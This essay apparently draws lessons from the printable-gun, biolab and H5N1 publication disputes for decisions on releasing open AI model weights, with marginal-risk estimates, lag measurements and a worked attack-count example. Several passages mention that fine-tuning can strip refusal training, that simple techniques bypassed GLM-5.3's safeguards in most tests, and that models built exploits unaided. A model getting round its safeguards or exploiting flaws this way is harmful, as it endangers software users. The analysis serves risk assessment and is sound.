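# Lessons from disputes over printable guns, community biolabs and dual-use research for releasing open AI model weights

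## What was disputed, and what a decision on model weights involves

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers, while others put them online for anyone to download. Models whose weights are released this way are called open-weight models.

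People disagree about whether companies should release the weights of their most capable models. Similar arguments have gone on since the 1990s over encryption software, amateur biology laboratories, papers on dangerous viruses and computer files for printing guns. All of these are dual-use, meaning they can be used for legitimate purposes and also for serious harm.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how closely beneficial and harmful uses can be linked, since finding a software flaw is the first step towards either repairing or exploiting it. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company launched the model with a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. In late September Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argued that the model poses a major cyberattack risk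 because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. Much of the industry leans the other way. In July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, 张 (2026) counted 133 signatories within four days, not including Anthropic.

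### What a download contains

A 2024 report by the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes weights as the values a model has learned by the end of training, in which a developer runs it on a vast number of examples. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment involving more than 100 experts, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

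They can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. They can fine-tune it, which means changing its behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of data. Some might do this to add a language the developer neglected, and others to undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They can store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, merge it with other models, and pass the result on. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traced both the main benefits and the main risks of open models to the fact that anyone can get the weights and alter them.

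The download usually lacks the training data and the training code, so "open source", the label companies like to use, is mostly wrong for these models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation with only the weights cannot rebuild the model on a different mix of data or try another architecture, and may reach a dead end if the developer stops releasing new versions. The missing parts matter less for misuse, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights as the part that lets others repurpose a model.

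Hardware is a more serious limit. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a thing available, from access, which is what people can do with it in practice. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, costing about $200,000 excluding the server. A small offshoot of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. The largest open models have since become much harder to run at home. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), priced those chips at 25.6 million yuan, or roughly $3.6 million. Estimates vary a lot, and 张 puts the cheapest workable setup at 2 million yuan.

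Few people will buy such a machine, and few need to, because they can pay a hosting company by use instead. Fireworks and Together AI, for example, were ready to serve Kimi K3 on the day of its release. The cost of the hardware is therefore a barrier mainly to people who want to run the largest models privately, since a hosting company may monitor how its customers use them.

### What the developer gives up

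A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, close accounts, change the safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI systems, lists similar controls and adds that the company has none of them over a downloaded copy.

A developer that releases model weights first loses the ability to recall them. It can ask Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, to delete the files, which deters casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so asking a site to delete the files would not have recalled it.

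Once the weights are released, the developer also loses the ability to monitor use, because it cannot see who runs the model or trace an incident back to a user. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers of closed models also have only a narrow view of what their customers end up doing, and that determined users get around the safeguards on hosted models too. However, a hosting company that discovers abuse can act on it.

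A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer make users update, and this loss gets less attention than it deserves. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a better version. Users who like the flaw will keep the old version, and businesses that built products on it may never switch.

### Four earlier disputes

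In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group started by law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Wilson wanted to put guns beyond the reach of gun control. The US State Department told him within days to take the files down, but copies had already spread widely. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general objected that people could use the files to make untraceable firearms, as well as assault weapons that the state bans. Guns made outside a licensed factory, usually without a serial number, are called privately made firearms or, more commonly, ghost guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court ruling on the state's measures, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that some of the files were ready to feed into a printer, some were design files that still needed work, and some were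 plain text about assembly methods and firearms law.

Community biolabs are shared laboratories open to people without a post at a university or company. They grew out of the DIYbio movement, which began in Massachusetts around 2008. Genspace, one of the first, followed in New York in 2010. Members wanted to do biology cheaply and openly, as others did programming. Hardly anyone called for a ban, but security officials and some biosecurity researchers worried about an accident, or about someone building a pathogen where no institution's safety committee would notice. Unlike the other disputes, this one concerned who should have the tools and skills, rather than whether to publish one particular dangerous thing.

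The pathogen papers date from 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, because it feared someone would use them to start a pandemic. The researchers answered that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry.

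The longest of the four disputes was over encryption code. In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and officials treated putting it on the internet as an export that required a licence. Phil Zimmermann had given away his encryption program PGP in 1991 so that ordinary people could keep their messages private. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department and the National Security Agency feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use such programs to make their messages unreadable.

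### How far weights resemble guns and viruses on paper

The encryption dispute concerned software that ran on any ordinary computer. Gun files, pathogen papers and model weights differ more from each other in what else a person needs to use them, so it helps to compare them.

| | Gun files | Pathogen papers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user still needs | A 3D printer, material, ammunition and some skill at assembly | A virology laboratory, biological materials and years of training | Suitable computers, or an account with a company that runs the model |
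| Cost of producing them | Low: months of work by a small group | High: years of work in secure laboratories | Hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, far less for small ones |
| Cost of using them | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Very high for anyone without an equipped laboratory | Little for small models or through a host; up to millions of dollars to run the largest privately |
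| How easily altered | Easily, with design software, though each change needs a test print | The text is easy to edit, but a new result takes new experiments | Easily, by fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the cost of training |
| Range of uses | One kind of object | Research on one group of viruses, and defence against them | Almost any task that involves text or code |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. A gun file makes a gun, or a part of one. If a state suppresses it, gun owners and people who care about the principle lose something, but almost no one else does. A model is a general tool. The same weights can be used to draft contracts, take medical notes and look for security holes in software, so withholding them prevents all of those uses. This generality also makes harm harder to estimate, because a pistol's effects are known, while an open-weight model has to be checked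 separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and any other misuse its users think of. Encryption code is the closest comparison in this respect, since it protected both banks and criminals.

The need for skill may also be a weaker safeguard for models than for papers. Most readers of a virology paper couldn't do the hard part, which the paper leaves to them, but a model may help them with it. Özcan and colleagues see broad agreement that future models are very likely to give significant help to motivated people with only average expertise, in fields from novel pathogens to automated cyberattacks. If that is right, models have made the years of training in the table's first row less of a barrier than they were in 2011.

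Altering a model also differs from altering a gun design. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources similar to those of the model's developer. Only the better equipped can rework a very large model, but they only have to do it once and can then publish the altered version for ordinary users to run. Gun designers also improve on each other's files, but anyone who wants a printed gun still has to make it, and make it well enough that it doesn't burst.

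The problem of publication carries over best to model weights. Gun design files, research papers and model weights are all information that can be copied at almost no cost, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

### The choices between closed and open

People often talk as if a developer either publishes or doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, with an example for most of them:

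1. Nobody outside the company can use the model at all (Google's Flamingo).
2. The public can use it, but only through a particular app or website (the image generator Midjourney v7).
3. Programmers can send it requests from their own software through an interface known as an API (Claude 4).
4. Customers can also fine-tune it through the API, while the weights stay on the company's servers (GPT-5).
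5. Anyone can download the weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1).
6. Anyone can download the weights, the training data and the code, under a licence that forbids certain uses (BLOOM, from the BigScience project).
7. Anyone can download all of it and do as they please.

A company can move from the second level to the fourth and back in an afternoon, but once it reaches the fifth, it can only stay there or open up further. Licences make up for this only to a limited extent. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

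The list also leaves out when people get access and who gets it, both of which a developer can vary. In a staged release, the developer gives more users access step by step, so that problems can show up while it is still able to respond. Under managed access, only people who have passed a check get the model. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in stages. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model through its own apps and API in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their arrival on 5 November. Z.ai combined both methods for GLM-5.3 and gave safety as its reason. Selected security firms tested the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then the company published the weights. Tse and colleagues, three of whom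 work at Z.ai, present this as a model of good practice. Anthropic's complaint about GLM-5.3 came after the staged release and concerned a problem that staging delays but does not prevent.

The framework is still useful because it sorts models into three classes. If the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile fine-tuning, the developer publishes the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer stages the release or restricts access. If the model crosses a risk threshold set in advance, the developer withholds the weights.

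To place a model in one of these classes, a developer has to start with marginal risk, the harm that a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so marginal risk changes quickly. The next questions are who else should review the model before release, since the developer has an interest in the result, and how far professional norms will restrain the developer if no rule does. If the risk still looks too high, the developer can limit who has access to the model or try to remove the dangerous capability, for instance by data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it.

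Governments can require a licence before publication, as the United States did for encryption, but they should then expect a court challenge from people who regard code as speech. After the weights are released, a government can only restrict what users still need to run them, mainly chips and hosting, or hold people responsible for publishing, keeping or using a dangerous file.

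## Estimating what a release adds and whether it can be undone

Anyone estimating marginal risk has to decide what to compare the release with. If an open model accurately answers a question about a dangerous virus, its release adds almost nothing when Wikipedia has the same answer, but it may add a lot when the only other source is a closed model that refuses to answer.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal in US policy. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater with large general-purpose models than with smaller models or ordinary tools such as search engines. It also had to come from models not yet released and go beyond the risk from open models already in circulation, because no ban can retrieve those.

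NTIA admitted that the evidence available in 2024 could hardly show whether a risk met all of these conditions. Researchers mostly study released models, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. The agency therefore recommended no restrictions for the time being and left open whether they might be needed later. It advised the government to watch for warning signs, and in particular to measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

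### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

NTIA drew on an academic framework published a few months earlier, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It adapts threat modelling, a method from computer security, and has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
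4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing harm and defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Five of the seven earlier misuse analyses graded in the framework paper left out at least one step. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. Only the analyses of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse material addressed every step at least in part. An incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, as the paper points out, but it can't show by itself that open models have made anything worse.

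They then worked through two cases themselves. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found clear evidence of added harm. People were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, which took far less skill than Photoshop, and many of the models could run on a phone. In the second case, automated searches for software flaws, they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

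The finding on software flaws is out of date. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before users receive them. In an experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases without human help. The researchers put the cost at about $1,000 of computing. The experiment shows what criminals could do with an open model, but not how many of them do it.

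NTIA also found in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but it warned that models with better multi-step reasoning might. Models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning, so a developer can't rely on that finding for a release in 2026.

### The Liberator files as a test of recall

NTIA assumes in its framework that nobody can reverse a release. The Liberator tested that assumption in May 2013. *Forbes* reported about 100,000 downloads of the pistol's files in the first two days. Defense Distributed then took the files down on the State Department's order, but users had already copied them to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that ignored such orders. Mirrors followed elsewhere, and anyone who wanted the files could still get them.

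An earlier attempt to remove gun designs had a similar result. In December 2012 Thingiverse, a popular site for sharing 3D-printing files, deleted the designs for gun parts its users had uploaded. Defense Distributed responded by opening its own site to host them.

The download count probably measures curiosity more than danger. Some copies of the single-shot Liberator burst when Australian police and US officials tested them. The pistol added very little in a country where it is easy to buy a proper handgun. Later designs were more serious. Hobbyists published plans for repeating pistols and rifles over the next few years, and in 2020 a group called Deterrence Dispensed released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine meant for people in places that restrict gun parts. Resistance fighters in Myanmar have built it and used it in combat.

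An analyst estimating the marginal risk of the Liberator in 2013 would have judged it low, and would have been about right for that one file. The estimate would have left out everything that other designers went on to make. It is hard to tell how much they owed to Wilson, because people were printing gun parts before he started, but his pistol certainly drew attention to the idea.

This part of the gun record applies directly to model weights. Users modify open models and publish the results, so an estimate that covers only the original release is too low. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the capability thresholds for concern lower for open models than for closed ones, because access controls reduce the risk from closed models.

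### Why crime figures cannot settle the question

If publishing gun files did harm, one would expect to see it in crime statistics. According to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the number of privately made firearms that US police recovered in connection with crimes and sent for tracing rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. People often cite this rise in arguments about printed guns.

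The rise in the ATF's count of guns without serial numbers is weak evidence of what the design files added. Most of these guns came from kits of nearly finished parts, which a buyer completes at home without a printer or a design file. The ATF can also count only the guns that police submit. Over the same years, police departments learned to recognise these guns and began submitting them, so some of the rise reflects better reporting.

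Few sources count printed guns separately from other privately made firearms. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control advocacy group, collected figures from police in about twenty US cities, who recovered around 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Even the 2024 total is small compared with the national figure for all privately made firearms. The cities aren't a representative sample, and the count may have risen because police got better at spotting printed parts.

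Even a perfect count of people caught with printed guns would not give the marginal risk, because that also depends on how many of them would otherwise have had another gun. Most of them probably would have in Texas, but probably very few in Japan or Britain, so the same file adds far more risk in those two countries.

Statistics on cyberattacks have similar problems. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws about two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The timing suggests a link, but disclosures also rise when defenders search harder, and closed models had become much better at finding flaws over the same period. Investigators would often be unable to tell which model an attacker had run in private.

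### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Because data on past harm are so poor, much of the debate has turned to how long an open model takes to match the best closed one, which researchers can measure. If the company with the best closed model withheld its weights, the public would wait roughly that long for an open equivalent.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in the period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least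 5% of the recalculations.

This test is generous, and when Epoch AI required the open model to have the strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI says even that might be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks (plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones) and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months, so on this measure the gap has slightly widened.

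Raschka (2026) used a simpler method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he counted how many days before its weights came out a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, was 64 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175.

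By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. A model's lag is therefore smallest on its release day, and two people can correctly report lags of two months and three months for the same model if they measure on different dates.

How far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills has to be tested separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human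 expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the newer GLM-5.3 using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can write working exploits. GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

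| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| Raschka | Overall capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| AISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Whether open models lag further behind closed ones in cyber skills than in general capabilities seems to depend on the tests and the model, so a developer would be unwise to rely much on the difference. The cyber lag appears longer on Epoch AI's two indexes, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of one from February 2026.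 Nearly all estimates of the lag fall between three and seven months.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview fits in the same range. The company announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. AISI cautioned that summer that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat such a jump. In September, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August, was also strong at building such cyberattacks.

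These lags apply only to a developer at the closed frontier. A company whose model is behind the frontier has to estimate when another open model will match its own, which may be much sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open models on 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out, so withholding them would have left the public without an open model of that quality for at least 29 days.

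### A worked example

With a lag in hand, the calculation itself is short:

Added harm = (monthly misuse with the release − monthly misuse without it) × months until an equivalent model is public

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. Suppose a company has a closed model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without a release, criminals carry out 10 serious attacks a month of the kind the model could help with. If the company publishes the weights, they carry out 30, so the release adds 20 attacks a month. It adds 60 attacks in all if an equivalent open model appears after three months, and 140 if that takes seven months.

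So far the example assumes that defenders do nothing. Suppose instead that they can use the model to find and repair the flaws. This takes them five months, after which open weights add 4 attacks a month instead of 20. The result then depends on when the defenders can start.

If the company gives defenders access from the beginning, whether or not it publishes the weights, a release still adds 60 attacks when the lag is three months. When the lag is seven months, it adds 108, from 20 a month for five months and 4 a month for two. If defenders get nothing until some open model is public, criminals get five months against unrepaired software whichever company publishes first, and withholding the weights just delays those five months. Over a long period, withholding then prevents only three or seven months of attacks at the lower rate of 4 a month, which comes to 12 or 28 attacks.

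| When defenders repair the flaws | Attacks added if an equivalent is public after 3 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 140 |
| After five months, with access to the model from the start | 60 | 108 |
| Five months after the first open release, with no earlier access | 12 | 28 |

On these assumptions, most of the value of withholding weights comes from what defenders do in the meantime. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it that way with Mythos Preview. The selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived.

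A short lag may still not give defenders enough time. With a lag of three months, the defenders in the example need another two months to finish when the equivalent model comes out. Criminals carry out another 40 attacks in those two months, even though the first company withheld its weights.

Five months may also be optimistic, because after a flaw is found, someone has to write the fix and users have to install it. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues shows that a published fix can itself lead attackers to the flaw before users get the update. The estimate should therefore include the time until most users have the fix, and the number of attacks may rise before it falls.

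The example also leaves out how open weights help defenders outside any selected group. A small software company that can't get into a restricted programme can download an open model and check its own code. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Any attacks these defenders prevent should be subtracted from the total. If they prevent enough, the total could be negative, meaning that the release made people safer.

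### The number nobody has measured

The longest estimate of the lag is just over three times the shortest, but the other number in the formula, the change in monthly misuse, is far less certain.

There are some indications that releasing a model's weights could add a lot to the risk of misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. This suggests attackers would get much less out of a closed model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result, but AISI also reports that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested recent open models. Low prices may encourage misuse as well. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,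 though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Lambert thinks the number is smaller than many people feared. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. After the October disclosures, he largely stood by his conclusion but was nervous about it, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repairs ahead.

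If Lambert is right, the release in the example might add 2 attacks a month instead of 20, and the totals would fall from 60 and 140 to 6 and 14. This uncertainty is much bigger than the disagreement about the lag. Even if a developer gives a precise lag, the total is still mostly a guess when the misuse figure is one, so a regulator should ask for a range. The regulator should also ask about rare disasters, since the average number of attacks per month is little help in estimating the chance of one that shuts down a hospital system.

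### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Developers who favour release often argue that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon publish one just as good. The argument has some force, and the formula already accounts for it by counting only the months until an equivalent is public. If an equivalent can already be downloaded, that number is zero, and withholding another copy protects nobody. The sites that mirrored the Liberator files in the summer of 2013 could reasonably have said this about their copies.

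More often, the developer expects an equivalent model but cannot yet point to one. It should then say when it expects that model to appear. If a competitor publishes one in three months, the release still adds 60 attacks in the example, and defenders with early access can use those months to repair software. The release may also lead competitors to publish sooner, since they can study the model and build on it. A developer that argues an equivalent would appear anyway should be able to name the other model and show test results for both.

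A deeper problem is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies finish equivalent models in the same week, and no third company can match them for seven months. Each assumes the other will publish, calculates that its own release adds nothing, and goes ahead. The result is 140 additional attacks that would not have happened if both had held back, yet each company can honestly calculate that it caused none. Each estimate is correct if the other company publishes, but both publish only because each assumes the other will.

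A similar problem arises over time if each release is compared only with the last, because every small increase in risk looks acceptable. Twenty releases that each add 5% to the risk would leave it more than two and a half times as high as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could add up in this way until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release against the developer's previous one, calling it a slippery slope. NTIA's framework is open to this objection, because it counts only what a new model adds to the open models already in circulation. The agency seems to have seen the danger, since it also wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

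One remedy is to make two comparisons. Comparing a model with what is already public shows what its release would change. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI model, shows how much this and earlier models add in total, and a developer or regulator can set a limit on that total in advance. The limit would do little if only one company observed it, because the others would keep releasing models and draw away its users. A regulator that can bind every company in its country could do more, but it has no authority over developers abroad, and the strongest open models currently come from China.

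## Having outsiders review a work before it is published

A developer estimating the marginal risk of its own model usually wants a low estimate, so it makes sense to have someone outside the company check it. How much the check achieves depends on when the outsiders see the work and what they can do if they object. In the dispute over the bird flu papers, the reviewers objected unanimously, but both papers still came out in full.

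### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2013

Ron Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security reviewer had read his paper. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the US government had funded both his project and Kawaoka's.

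Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse. Its 25 voting members come from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors asked for the review, but Epstein (2025) says in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that US officials did.

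Whoever asked for the review, the board could only advise. It had no legal power to stop the papers or order changes to them. It also reviewed the work only after the altered viruses existed and a conference audience had heard the main result.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper with its full methods. Its members thought the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. They also worried, though less, about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. They still expected authorised researchers to receive the full text.

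In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They defended their research but accepted that the public debate needed time. They extended the pause several times, and it lasted a year. It covered only new experiments, so it did not settle what should happen to the two papers.

The board's advice depended on someone sharing the full text with flu researchers and health agencies while keeping it from everyone else. They would have had to decide who qualified in every country with bird flu, and take responsibility for any leak. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. In February, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from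 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised versions, which included more information about how easily the viruses spread. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, still thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable others to repeat the work, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for it.

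It is hard to say how much the board was persuaded by evidence and how much it just gave up on its earlier recommendation. In March, its consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. If the early drafts had made the viruses look worse than they were, the review at least produced clearer papers. But Berns's account suggests that the board would have been stuck even without new data. Its only realistic options were to recommend publishing the papers or suppressing them, and it had recommended something in between that nobody could carry out.

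### A journal publishes the horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built a complete horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, and nobody has detected it in the wild since the mid-1980s, according to Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*. The paper raised concern because horsepox is related to smallpox. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and the virus officially survives in only two secure laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States.

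Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that the horsepox paper made it technically easier to recreate smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, disputed those benefits. The work was meant as a step towards a new smallpox vaccine, but he found the scientific case for that weak and the business case even weaker.

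The paper's defenders argued, in effect, that its marginal risk was small. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) called the concern valid but saw no major change in the likelihood that anyone would bring smallpox back. In *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) wrote that much of the information was already in the literature, so the paper might be useful only to experienced actors. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that their work was dual-use research of concern, the official term for research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. They argued that synthetic biology had already weakened the protection gained by locking up the last stocks of a virus, and cited the earlier reconstruction of poliovirus.

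Thiel's view deserves some caution because he was also the academic editor who handled the paper for *PLOS ONE*. But the journal had a separate committee for dual-use papers, which decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. *Science* had earlier rejected the paper, partly because of the work a dual-use review would involve. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, so when journals review independently, the least cautious one decides what becomes public.

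Reviewers of US research grants would not have caught the re-creation of horsepox virus, because the US rules covered only federally funded research. Researchers at a Canadian university did the work, and Imperiale (2018) notes in *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* that Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for it.

### Reviewing proposals instead of manuscripts

In 2007, the biosecurity board proposed checking research at an earlier stage. Successive administrations did not officially respond until the bird flu dispute, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The government then acted quickly, and in March 2012 it told funding agencies to screen proposals that involved both one of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and one of seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Epstein points out that this rule would have caught both bird flu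 projects before they started.

A stricter rule followed in 2013 for H5N1 alone. It covered experiments that made the virus transmissible between mammals. The health department would fund one only if, among other conditions, the same virus could arise naturally and no safer method would answer the question. Officials above the funding agency also had to approve the experiment. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. If a virus would never arise naturally, research on it protects nobody, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it.

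This condition resembles a developer's claim that an equivalent model will soon appear anyway. Both justify the work partly on the grounds that the danger could arise without it. But when the biosecurity board recommended rules for all such research in 2016, it wanted scientific evidence that nature could produce the pathogen, whereas a developer can usually just assert that a competitor is close behind.

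In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The health department resumed funding in December 2017, when it adopted a general procedure for reviewing such proposals.

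Reviewers considered only four proposals under that procedure between 2018 and 2024. They approved two after changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits. The department funded only the parts of the third that did not involve enhanced pathogens, and it refused to fund the fourth. The review changed or stopped all four projects without anyone having to suppress a finished result.

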